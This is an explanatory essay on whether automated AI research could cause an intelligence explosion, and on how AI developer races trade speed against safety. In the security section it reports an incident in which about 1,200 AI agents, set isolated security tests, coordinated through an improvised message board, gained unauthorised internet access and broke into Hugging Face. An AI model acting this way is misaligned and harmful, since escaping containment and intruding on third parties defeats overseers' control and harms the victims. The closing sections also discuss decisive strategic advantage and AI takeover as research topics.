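If research effort has grown at a steady rate for a long time, cumulative effort grows at the same rate, and *r* is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. In Forethought's March 2025 report, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson apply this method to algorithms in general. On large datasets, the median family of algorithms became about 28% more efficient each year. The number of programmers and computer science graduates in the United States grew by about 7% a year, so *r* is about 4. Eth and Davidson call the assumptions behind this figure questionable.

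For fields closer to AI, the estimates come from Epoch AI, which measured effort by the number of researchers in a field.

| Field | Central estimate of *r* |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 (range 0.8 to 2.4) |
| Reinforcement learning, by the amount of data it needs | 1.6 |
| Solvers for logic problems | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | About 4 |

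Of these fields, Eth and Davidson consider image recognition the most relevant to today's AI. They think its estimate of *r* is probably too low, because it covers only the efficiency of training. Better fine-tuning and software around the model multiply the gains from training and might double *r*. New abilities, which efficiency figures mostly miss, might double it again. Their best guess is that *r* is between about 1 and 4.

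They then lower the range to about 0.5 to 2 if the supply of chips stops growing. All the historical gains came while researchers had more and more computing power for experiments. Each increase in scale also let them look for algorithms nobody could try before, so there were always new easy gains to find. With a fixed number of chips, that source of easy gains would run out.

Eth and Davidson see ways around the shortage. More efficient algorithms reduce the computing power each experiment needs, and small experiments can predict the results of large ones. OpenAI forecast some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. Training may also take less time. If it became 30 times more efficient, a developer could cut each run to a third of its length and use the remaining factor of ten to train a larger model. These remedies are plausible, but none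 has been tried with the chip supply held constant, and the adjusted range includes values above and below the threshold of 1.

Later work has not narrowed the range much. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) cite central estimates of *r* from 1.2 to 1.9 for three fields of AI research. They calculate that if *r* stayed at those levels after full automation, and nothing else slowed research, progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half.

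### Efficiency and capability

Using a single *r* means treating research labour as one quantity, so that enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. Karthik Tadepalli, an economist at the research organisation GovAI, thinks this is implausible. He points out that the standard growth equation implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

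Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* splits AI progress into efficiency and capability. Efficiency is the amount of research an AI produces per unit of computing power on tasks it can already do. Capability is the share of research tasks it can do. Neither can sustain an intelligence explosion alone, so Tadepalli calculates a separate return for each, and both returns have to be above 1 for an explosion to be sustained.

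The returns for efficiency are the familiar ratio of two growth rates. AI becomes about 2.5 times more efficient each year, and the staff of leading AI companies has grown about 2.4 times a year since late 2022. In logarithms, that is

*r*<sub>E</sub> = 0.92 / 0.86 = 1.07.

Each doubling of research effort makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, slightly above the twofold gain needed to sustain the next doubling.

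Capability is harder to measure, because nobody has a full list of research tasks. Tadepalli infers it from METR's time horizons, on the assumption that an AI can do every task shorter than its horizon and none that is longer. The lengths of 96 tasks that METR timed with skilled people suggest that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work still left to humans. His formula is

*r*<sub>C</sub> = *k* · *s* · *g*<sub>h</sub> / ((1 − σ) · *g*<sub>R</sub>).

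Here *g*<sub>h</sub> is the growth rate of the time horizon (1.93, or about sevenfold a year), and *s* is the share of that growth due to software rather than larger training runs (46%). *k* describes how quickly long tasks become rarer (1.31), σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks (0.61), and *g*<sub>R</sub> is the growth rate of research staff (0.86). The result is 3.45.

Capability has such high returns because time horizons have grown so fast and because research tasks are complements, so the last few tasks that only humans can do limit what a great deal of AI labour can achieve. With unlimited computing power, halving the share of such tasks would raise the limit on research almost sixfold. Efficiency has no such multiplier and has grown only slightly faster than the number of researchers.

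Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations, drawing each input from a range that reflects the published evidence.

| | Baseline | 95% interval | Simulations above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency returns | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 56% |
| Capability returns | 3.45 | 0.60–8.22 | 85% |
| Lower of the two | 1.07 | 0.44–2.21 | 49% |

An explosion occurred in 49% of the simulations. In another 37%, only capability passed the threshold, and in 7%, only efficiency did. Tadepalli warns that 49% is not the probability of an explosion, because it depends on the ranges he chose. He is more confident that efficiency is the weaker of the two, which held in 80% of the simulations.

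The rate of efficiency progress also accounts for 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than all the other inputs combined. Explosions occurred in 85% of the simulations in the fifth with the fastest efficiency progress and in none of those in the slowest fifth. Tadepalli averaged four estimates of this rate, giving half the weight to the first and a sixth to each of the others. Dividing each estimate by the growth in research staff shows how much depends on which one is used.

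| Evidence | Efficiency gain per year | Efficiency returns from this estimate alone |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of running open models at a fixed score on science questions, adjusted for cheaper hardware | 3.2 times | 1.36 |
| Computing power needed to train a language model to a fixed level | 2.7 times | 1.15 |
| Computing power needed to train an image-recognition model to a fixed level | 2.5 times | 1.07 |
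| Language-model improvements that help equally at every scale | 1.09 times | 0.10 |

The last row, from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, is an outlier, but it may be the most relevant when the number of chips is fixed, because it excludes gains that depend on larger training runs.

### Whether AI labour can replace experiments

In Tadepalli's model, chips are used only to run AI researchers. In practice, researchers also need chips to run experiments and train new models, an omission he calls critical. One could correct for this by counting computing power for experiments as a research input alongside staff. By that measure, research inputs grew at a logarithmic rate of about 1.15 a year instead of 0.86, and the same efficiency gains imply returns of only 0.8.

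The model also leaves out some routes to faster progress. It would treat an AI with better judgement than any human about which experiments to run as only more efficient at that task. The share of tasks done by humans shrinks but never reaches zero, so the model can't describe fully automated research.

The missing experiments matter less if researchers can make up for them by thinking harder. In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate how far they can from how OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and DeepSeek divided their research budgets between staff and computing power as relative prices changed between 2014 and 2024. Tadepalli cites their two conflicting results. In one, the elasticity of substitution is 2.58, so AI labour can easily replace computing power. In the other it is −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in their model, but the margin of error includes zero, which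 would mean that labour cannot replace computing power at all.

Both results come from the same budgets, in which the companies spent a growing share of their research money on computing power over the period. The first calculation measures computing power in arithmetic operations, which became much cheaper. A company that spends a larger share of its budget on something as its price falls is using it to replace other things. The second calculation measures computing power in experiments close to the size of the largest training runs, which became more expensive. If arithmetic becomes ten times cheaper but the largest runs use a thousand times as much of it, each such experiment costs a hundred times more. Since the companies spent a larger share on these experiments even as the price rose, they evidently can't do without them.

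If the first result is right, a growing population of AI researchers could keep speeding up progress on a fixed number of chips, provided *r* is above 1. If the second is right, the number of large experiments limits progress, and extra researchers soon add nothing. Better algorithms would not allow more of these experiments, because developers would also use the algorithms to build better leading models, and testing ideas at that level would still take the same share of the chips.

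Whitfill and Wu prefer the second calculation but don't put much weight on it. They lacked yearly figures for research computing, so they assumed that every company always had the same ratio of research computing to training computing as OpenAI had in 2024. That assumption nearly fixes the number of large experiments a company could run, which is one of the quantities the calculation is supposed to compare.

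Chan, Winter and colleagues conclude that a software explosion looks impossible if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs, and that nobody knows whether they need to. If AI researchers learned to draw the same conclusions from experiments a thousandth of the size, they could run a thousand times as many, but this would be a one-time gain. For research to continue to accelerate, they would have to keep getting better at learning from small experiments.

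### The pace of progress in 2026

Growth in time horizons measures the rate of AI progress, whatever its cause. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, which is a tenfold increase each year. On its coding and optimisation tasks, models usually matched or beat the skilled people it tested. Tadepalli had used a doubling time of 131 days. Using METR's figure instead would raise his estimate of capability returns to about 4.1 but leave his estimate of efficiency returns at 1.07, so it hardly changes his conclusion.

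AI may be improving more slowly at real research than on tests. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* cites OpenAI's records of how its own staff use AI. In those records, the length of real tasks that models completed 80% of the time grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart of progress on test tasks predicted. METR's tasks have clear goals and automatic scoring. When METR rated an earlier set on 16 features that make real work messy, the average task had about three and none had more than eight.

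Progress on tests can also speed up for reasons other than automated research. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* finds that progress clearly accelerated on several measures, which seems to coincide with the arrival of reasoning models in 2024. These models learn best from tasks with checkable answers, so the acceleration may not extend to other work. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post, attributes the faster pace to rapidly rising spending on reinforcement learning and predicts that it will slow once that spending is a sizeable share of all computing costs.

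The closest look inside a company is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Over 11 weeks, METR's staff examined internal data and interviewed about 15 people. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, although 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them. This estimate also measures the rate of AI progress, and it relies partly on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. Scores on that index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8).

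The estimated acceleration depends on the method and on which models are included. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable choices gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and that including every developer's models gave 1.4. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* says that someone who looked only at public models could still argue that the pace had not changed, apart from one jump.

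METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guessed that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, but that other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. It saw no bottleneck likely to stop progress within 12 months, though its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the investigation.

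Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the cuts, saying the details could help other developers go faster. He agreed with many of the conclusions but wrote that it was "hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up research, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

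### What developers report about their own work

AI companies' own figures are much larger than METR's, mostly because they measure something else. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's developers each produced eight times as much code as before coding agents, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*. This figure measures the amount of code, and Anthropic said it almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity.

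Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, argues that the eightfold increase in code suggests that researchers' other work sped up too, or that they now write more code for each result. If other work were a strict bottleneck, researchers who used to spend half their time coding could at most double the amount of code they produce, however fast coding became.

Staff estimates also measure output. In March 2026, the median estimate among 130 Anthropic employees was that AI had raised their output fourfold. By the autumn, users of the company's best internal model put the gain at about 12 times on average, in informal polls and interviews described in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. People may be poor judges of their own output, but a twelvefold gain in their work would be consistent with a twofold gain in the company's progress. By Amdahl's law, if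 55% of the work went 12 times faster and the rest, such as waiting for training runs, stayed at the same speed, the whole would go about twice as fast.

A third figure from Anthropic is the share of research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision. Chan, Winter and colleagues report that it rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. That is a rapid change, but the automated tasks may not have been the ones that limited progress.

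In early 2025, METR ran a controlled experiment in which 16 experienced developers worked on 246 real tasks from open-source projects they knew well. METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each task. The developers took 19% longer when AI was allowed, although they believed it had made them faster. The models of 2026 are far more capable, so the result is weak evidence of how they affect speed, but it is a good reason to trust controlled experiments over self-reports.

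METR's follow-up in late 2025 included 57 developers, but it had problems with time records and with which tasks people submitted. If developers hold back the tasks on which they would most miss AI, the experiment will understate the benefit. As AI becomes more useful, it also gets harder to find people willing to work without it. Even a perfect trial of this kind would measure only how quickly people finish given tasks, not whether those tasks led to better AI.

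### What AI researchers expect

Field, Douglas and Krueger invited 182 researchers and interviewed 25 of them in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Seven of the 25 worked at leading AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were academics, and the other five worked elsewhere in industry or at nonprofits.

Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Only two clearly rejected the idea that AI could recursively improve itself, but 16 expressed some doubt that growth would be explosive. Eleven mentioned computing power as a possible limit, and five mentioned data. Fifteen distinguished coming up with good research ideas from carrying them out, and often expected coming up with ideas to be harder to automate. Two thought the real difficulty would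 be telling good ideas from bad ones.

Researchers at leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. Company researchers said they had watched earlier objections fail one after another. Sceptics replied that companies have investors to impress. Both explanations could be true, and we can't tell from the interviews which group is right. Ten of the participants came through personal contacts and recommendations, so the sample was not random. The interviews also took place before the acceleration that METR measured, so some of these views may have changed.

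### How to recognise a real feedback loop

A company can use AI to speed up its research without creating a self-sustaining loop. Suppose it buys enough chips to run ten times as much AI labour, and its research goes twice as fast. AI caused the speedup, but the company would have to buy still more chips to repeat it. In a software intelligence explosion, the extra labour has to come from better software running on the same chips.

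Chan, Winter and colleagues judge that productivity gains had not yet reached the level needed for an explosion, but that newer systems were probably getting close. The following observations would help test this.

| Observation | If progress depends on more chips and spending | If software feedback sustains itself |
|---|---|---|
| Time per doubling of efficiency, with chips and human staff constant | Gets longer | Gets shorter |
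| Pace of progress when the supply of chips grows more slowly | Falls | Keeps rising |
| More AI researchers with the same chips for experiments | Soon stop helping | Keep helping |
| Giving a better model to some research teams, with equal computing budgets | Changes their results little | Improves their results, by enough to offset harder problems |

Companies are unlikely to hold their chips and staff constant, so researchers would have to separate the effects of each input, using figures that companies rarely publish. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose tracking how a company divides its computing power between uses, how many researchers it employs, how they spend their time, and how much of the research budget goes to computing rather than people. If efficiency began to double every six months instead of every year, these records would show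 whether the company had also doubled its staff or quadrupled its experiments.

A company could get stronger evidence by running an experiment. It could give a new model to a random half of its research teams a few months before the others, and vary how many chips each team had for experiments. Comparing the improvements each team found would show how much the model helped and how far AI labour could replace experiments. The teams would have to keep their discoveries from one another until the end, and few companies competing with others would want to wait.

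## What competition does to the value of a gain

A developer that holds back a better model for a few months, even for a useful experiment, gives its rivals time to catch up. The model's value therefore depends partly on what everyone else has. Some of the value of a gain remains when all competitors share it. If AI helps laboratories find a cure five years sooner, patients benefit equally whether one laboratory became faster or all of them did. Other value is positional. The profit from trading on fresh news goes to whoever trades first, so if every trader becomes ten times faster, the same trader still wins.

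In Hutter's simulated society, nobody inside notices a speedup that everyone shares. Competitors are like members of that society, so a speedup they all share gives none of them an advantage over the others. A disease is like the world outside. It develops at its own pace, so faster research gains on it even if all researchers speed up.

Many gains have both kinds of value. Suppose two drug companies each need ten years to develop a treatment, and the first to finish gets a patent worth $1 billion. If AI halves the time for one of them, that company gets the patent and patients get the treatment five years sooner. If AI halves the time for both, patients still get the treatment five years sooner, but each company again has an even chance of getting the patent. Chan, Winter and colleagues suggest that an intelligence explosion could bring cures forward by years or decades. Patients would benefit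 whichever developer came first.

### How much a small lead is worth

Economists use a contest function to describe how an advantage affects the chance of winning. For two rivals with speeds *x* and *y*, a common version gives the first rival a chance of

*x*<sup>*m*</sup> / (*x*<sup>*m*</sup> + *y*<sup>*m*</sup>).

The exponent *m* measures how strongly speed affects the chance of winning. When *m* is 1, the contest is like a raffle with one ticket per unit of speed. As *m* grows, the faster rival becomes almost certain to win.

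| Leader's edge in speed | *m* = 1 | *m* = 2 | *m* = 10 | Faster side takes all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50.2% | 50.5% | 52.5% | 100% |
| 20% | 55% | 59% | 86% | 100% |
| 100% | 67% | 80% | 99.9% | 100% |

Multiplying both speeds by ten leaves every figure in the table unchanged, but each rival still has a reason to pay for more speed. If cost is proportional to speed, two equal rivals reach an equilibrium when each spends *m*/4 of the prize. With a $1 billion prize, each spends $250 million when *m* is 1. When *m* is 2, each spends $500 million, so together they use up the whole prize, and the odds are still even. When *m* is above 2, this equilibrium breaks down because each rival would spend more than it could expect to win.

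A small lead does less to raise the chance of winning when luck plays a larger part in the contest. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) expect small leads to matter less when researchers must search a wide range of ideas for one that works. They expect leads to matter more when the technology is a new version of an existing one, because it is clearer how effort leads to success.

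The way the prize is awarded also affects how much a small advantage is worth. If a rival with a 55% chance of winning each round plays 101 independent rounds and the overall winner takes everything, the rival wins about 84% of the time. If each round has its own prize, the rival gets about 55% of the money. A small advantage also makes less difference to the reward when customers can easily switch to a later product.

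The outcome of some contests depends on the gap in time between rivals rather than the ratio of their speeds. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, assumes that each month of head start multiplies a developer's odds against a rival by about 1.08. If two developers need 20 and 24 months, the leader has a 57% chance of winning the prize. If both become ten times faster, the gap shrinks from four months to 12 days and the leader's chance falls to 51%. In such a contest, a shared speedup shrinks the leader's advantage unless each day of head start also becomes more valuable.

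### The race in financial trading

High-frequency trading, in which computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, provides the best measurements of a race for speed. In 2015 Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim published a study of a futures contract and a fund that both follow the same index of American shares. When the price of one moves, the other briefly lags, and a fast trader can profit from the difference.

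Competition made traders faster without reducing the profit from being first. The Richmond Fed reports that the median trading opportunity lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and only 7 milliseconds in 2011, but was just as profitable. The profit persisted because the exchange handles orders one at a time, in the order they arrive, so one order comes first even if all traders see the news at the same instant and have identical machines. Budish, Cramton and Shim put the value of this one trade at about $75 million a year.

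Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"*, measured such races across a whole exchange. Ordinary market data leave out failed orders, so they show who won a race but not who else tried. The researchers obtained every message that traders sent to the London Stock Exchange about 350 large companies during nine weeks in 2015, including those that came too late.

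"Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading 'Arms Race'" found an average of 537 races a day between trading firms in the shares of each of the 100 largest companies on the London Stock Exchange, about one a minute. The winner was usually ahead by 5 to 10 millionths of a second. In about 4% of races, the winning message arrived slightly later than a losing one, but small random delays in the exchange's computers put it first. Races accounted for about 22% of the trading volume in these companies' shares.

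Six firms won 82% of the races. The average race was worth only about £2, but Aquilina and colleagues estimate that the total comes to around $5 billion a year in the world's stock markets. Investors pay for this through slightly worse prices. Anyone offering to trade at a stated price risks a faster firm accepting it just after it goes out of date, and covers that risk by offering everyone a worse price. Eliminating the races would reduce this cost of trading by an estimated 17%.

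One remedy is to collect orders for a short interval and process them together, so that arriving a microsecond earlier gives no advantage. This would keep the useful part of automation, which has made trading cheaper overall. *A Theory of Stock Exchange Competition and Innovation* (2020) reports that all 13 American stock exchanges still processed orders continuously.

The lesson also applies to AI wherever many systems see the same opportunity and the first to claim it takes everything, as would happen if AI agents competed for a limited supply of concert tickets. Language models are far too slow for the trading races themselves. Even at 750 tokens a second, producing one token takes over a hundred times as long as the usual winning margin.

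Competition between AI developers is less like trading. Customers can still switch to a better model that comes out a month later, and a better model creates value that did not exist before. Developers also compete on price and reliability. But no single organisation sets the rules for AI development, whereas an exchange can end a wasteful race by changing its rules.

### Attack and defence in computer security

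In computer security, equal gains for both sides can change who is ahead. Suppose attackers need five days to turn a newly published software flaw into a working attack, while defenders need one day to write a fix and 29 to test and install it everywhere. The defenders' systems are then exposed for 25 days.

If AI makes attackers ten times faster and writes repairs ten times faster, the attack is ready in half a day and the repair is in place after 29.1 days. The exposure grows to 28.6 days because most of the defenders' work has not sped up. If testing and installation also become ten times faster, the exposure falls to 2.5 days. A shared gain in thinking speed therefore helps the side with less work to do besides thinking.

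Chan, Winter and colleagues think security is one of the fields where attack and defence could keep pace with each other, because most of the work is digital. They contrast it with biology, where AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines. Viruses spread by themselves, but people have to manufacture vaccines and give them to each recipient. However, installing a repair on hospital equipment is more like giving a vaccine than writing code.

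Defenders have one advantage, because they can search their own software before releasing it. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and an attacker has an even chance of finding each one that remains. If the defender had a 90% chance of removing each flaw, the attacker has a 99% chance of finding at least one. If the defender's chance rises to 99%, the attacker's falls to 39%, and at 99.9% it falls to 5%. These figures assume that the two searches are independent. If both sides use copies of the same model, the attacker will tend to miss the same flaws as the defender. The similarity that makes voting among copies less useful can therefore help a defender who searches first.

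Concurrency helps in searching for flaws, because different copies can examine different parts of a program. An incident in 2026 shows that copies can also share their work in an attack. OpenAI had given roughly 1,200 agents security tests to complete in isolation. According to Chan, Winter and colleagues, the agents set up an improvised message board, gained unauthorised access to the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to obtain private information.

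### Which gains a racing developer buys

Different rivalries reward different gains.

| Rivalry | Gains that help most | What others keep if every rival gains equally |
|---|---|---|
| Trading on public news | Speed and bandwidth | Very little |
| Finding software flaws | Concurrency and memory | Safer software, if defenders search first |
| Stopping an attack in progress | Speed | Less damage, if the defence responds in time |
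| Selling AI services | Concurrency, and speed for users who are waiting | Lower prices and better service |
| Developing the next model | Concurrency for separate experiments, speed for dependent steps | Earlier benefits and earlier risks |

A developer in a race should first buy whatever brings its next model forward most for the money. That will often be more copies, because the developer can quickly move chips from other work to research, whereas specialised hardware takes time to acquire and fast service costs extra. The economist Robin Hanson made the related point in the magazine Extropy (1994) that very fast digital copies of human brains might not at first repay the cost of their hardware, because their colleagues and the processes they managed would still run at human speed.

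Extra speed becomes more attractive near the end of a project, when the remaining steps depend on one another. Suppose ten days of token generation remain and extra copies can't shorten them. Generating tokens 2.5 times faster saves six days. Under Gan's assumption about the value of a head start, six days raise a developer's chance of beating one equal rival by about 0.4 percentage points, which is worth roughly $37 million if the prize is $10 billion. If the rival also buys the speed, the odds return to even, though both developers have paid for it.

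A developer can save the same six days without new hardware by skipping safety tests. That advantage also disappears once a rival skips them, but the extra danger remains.

### Cutting precautions to get ahead

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of this temptation. Each of *n* teams has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. That AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster otherwise.

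A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures enmity. If *e* is 0, the team doesn't care who succeeds, and if *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. When *μ* is large, differences in capability matter more than anything a team can gain by cutting safety.

The simplest case is one in which no team knows any capabilities, including its own. If a team lowers its safety by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Winning instead of letting an equally careful rival win is worth *se*, so the expected gain is *εse*/*μ*. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in that case it now faces *ε* more risk, at a cost of *ε*/*n*. The two balance when

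*s* = *μ*/(*en*),

or at full safety if this is above 1. With a *μ* of 2, an *e* of 1 and five teams, safety falls to 0.4. Every team still has a one-in-five chance of winning, exactly as if all had been fully careful, but the chance of disaster is 60%.

If teams know only their own capability, the weaker ones cut safety more. If all capabilities are public, the leader has to cut safety only enough to discourage the second-placed team, and it chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by *e*. With a lead of 0.3 and an *e* of 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.6. The second team would have to cut its own safety to just under 0.3 to overtake. That would be worth no more to it than letting the leader go ahead, which is worth half of 0.6, or 0.3.

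The table gives the chance of disaster when *μ* is 2.

| Teams and enmity | No capabilities known | Each team knows its own | All capabilities public |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Adding teams usually increases the danger, as does giving them more information. But adding teams can reduce it when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a great deal. With *μ* = 5 and *e* = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to 1.3%. The risk falls because only weak teams cut precautions, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams.

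### What changes when luck and responses matter

The finding that information is dangerous depends heavily on the model's assumptions. Armstrong and colleagues assume that the highest score always wins, which is the steepest possible contest. Emery-Xu and colleagues instead model a contest that allows for luck. When information is public in that contest, rivals who learn they are far apart compete less, but those who learn they are close cut safety sharply. They found that public information is less risky than private information, except in very steep contests.

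The outcome also depends on how hostile the rivals are. In a model of competition between states, *Safety Not Guaranteed* finds that a moderately hostile state that has fallen behind uses a risky technology only if it catches up with the leader.

Another objection is that each team chooses its level of safety once and can't respond to what the others do. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two firms that advance until they decide to stop for good. When the risk is high enough, each would rather stop if the other does. If each sees immediately when the other stops, both stop by a predictable point. If the news arrives too slowly, racing until disaster can become self-sustaining. But when firms doubt each other's rationality, quicker news can tempt each to wait for the other to stop first.

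*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models firms that can slow down and speed up again while safety research advances steadily. The firms race when risk is low and can restrain themselves without a regulator when it is high. At intermediate risk, either outcome is possible. Restraint is harder to sustain if firms can hide their progress, because one can build a larger lead before the other responds.

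*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) offers some evidence on how people behave in such races. Participants played in pairs, repeatedly choosing between a safe move of one step and an unsafe move of 1.5 steps. Unsafe moves also paid more immediately, but increased the player's own risk of a setback after winning or tying. Raising the maximum risk from 60% to 90% made no significant difference, contrary to the researchers' prediction.

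In a later, exploratory analysis, the 338 participants tended to play unsafe after their opponent had done so, and when they were behind. This fits the idea that rivals drive one another to take risks. But the participants were not running companies, and the danger fell only on the player who took the risk, whereas an AI disaster could harm everyone.

Gan's model separates the effect of competition from the effect of shared danger. It covers the period from when AI automates machine-learning engineering to when it surpasses human experts in every field. In the main scenario, three racing developers get through this period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If they followed a common rule that maximised their joint payoff, they would take 69 months and the risk would fall to 6%. If a head start mattered half as much, the race would take 29 months and the risk would be 49%.

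The 18 months and the 75% are assumptions from a scenario by another group, the AI Futures Project, so these figures are useful mainly for comparison. They suggest that the steepness of the contest can matter as much as the number of competitors, since going from three developers to two lowers the risk to 53%.

In Gan's model, positional value would disappear if all developers published their discoveries immediately. None could get ahead, and they would slow to the pace of the common rule. In practice, releases come late, companies keep some research private, and published findings also reach foreign rivals. In September 2026 six leading AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which provides for safety controls and audits but does not limit speed, so in the model it would not slow the race.

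### Lower prices for users

When a gain loses its positional value for a developer, someone else may receive that value. Suppose a job costs $10 in computing and competition keeps the price at about $10. A developer that halves its cost can charge $9.90 and keep $4.90 per job. When its rivals catch up, the price falls towards $5, and the saving passes from the developer to users. In the trading race, by contrast, faster machines don't change the size of the prize, and other investors pay for that prize. The falling price of fast AI service in 2026 is consistent with competition that benefits users, although better engineering may explain much of the fall.

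Copying could make this effect very strong. In his article for Extropy, Hanson imagined a digital copy of a contract lawyer who agrees to be copied again as long as each copy can earn an acceptable living. Even if few lawyers agreed to this, their copies could multiply until the wage fell to the lowest that any of them would accept. Clients would get cheap legal work and total wealth would rise, but other lawyers would lose their jobs or much of their pay.

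Prices need not fall all the way to the running cost. Hanson expected owners to charge more to recover the cost of training, and some groups of copies to limit their own numbers to keep prices up. A developer with no close rival could also keep most of the benefit of a gain. Fudenberg and Koh note critics' warning that government intervention in AI development could mainly protect the profits of established firms.

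Gan's model leaves out both what customers gain and what developers earn from them. Lower prices do not compensate for a catastrophe, but the model can't be used to weigh one against the other. The common rule's 69 months were therefore calculated without considering patients who wait longer for a cure. The omission may also exaggerate the race. When the model has four developers, each devotes 95% of its computing power to making AI more capable and 5% to safety, which leaves none for serving customers. Real developers need customers' money to pay for chips, so they can't put all their computing power into the race.

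## When a developer's lead becomes decisive

In most of these rivalries, a developer that loses one round can compete in the next, but not if a rival gets far enough ahead to defeat everyone else. Bostrom called such a lead a decisive strategic advantage, which he defined as a level of technological and other advantages high enough for "complete world domination".

Under this definition, a lead can be decisive even if the leader never tries to use it. Whether it is decisive also depends on the opposition. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that a technology that would have let its owner rule the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today, and that domination may be much harder than destruction. A country that could destroy every rival's cities but could not stop them from retaliating with nuclear weapons would not have a decisive strategic advantage. An AI could therefore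 cause a catastrophe without having such an advantage.

### From months to a ratio

The same lead in months can be a small or a large lead in capability, depending on how fast the field is moving. If a follower repeats the leader's progress exactly, but later, the ratio between them is

ratio = 2<sup>lead / doubling time</sup>.

The table uses METR's doubling time for time horizons, 3.6 months, and two shorter ones.

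| Doubling time | 3-month lead | 6-month lead | 12-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | 1.8 | 3.2 | 10 |
| 1.8 months | 3.2 | 10 | 102 |
| 0.9 months | 10 | 102 | about 10,300 |

The gap also widens while doublings are getting shorter. If the first doubling takes 3.6 months and each later one takes half as long as the one before, the leader finishes three in 6.3 months. A follower six months behind is then only 0.3 months into its first, and the ratio between them is about 7.6, compared with 3.2 if every doubling took 3.6 months.

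Progress on at least one measure has sped up this abruptly. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, examined OpenAI's figures for log-perplexity, which falls as a model gets better at predicting text. It fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. The faster trend covers less than a year, and the test text came from one company's own code.

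A tenfold lead in time horizon does not make a developer ten times as powerful. Tadepalli's estimate of how longer horizons automate research implies that if a follower's models can do 90% of research work, the models of a leader with ten times the horizon can do about 99.5%. The advantage this gives the leader could be small or enormous, depending on how much the tasks still left to humans slow down the rest. Power also depends on money, allies, weapons and the number of model copies a developer can run, none of which a time horizon measures.

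### Hanson and Yudkowsky on pulling away

Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013), in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, a collection of blog posts mostly from 2008, disagreed about whether one project could get so far ahead. Hanson imagined a company called UberTool that develops tools that help improve one another. It keeps the main improvements to itself until its costs are low enough to enter and dominate most industries. He asked why a small AI project should have a better chance of taking over the world than UberTool.

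In Hanson's view, the computer scientist Douglas Engelbart came closest to trying UberTool's plan. In the 1960s his team built computer tools to help it build better ones, and in 1968 it demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. But the tools didn't make the team radically more productive. The team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson concluded that a few key insights are rarely enough, because most tools also need thousands of small ones, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

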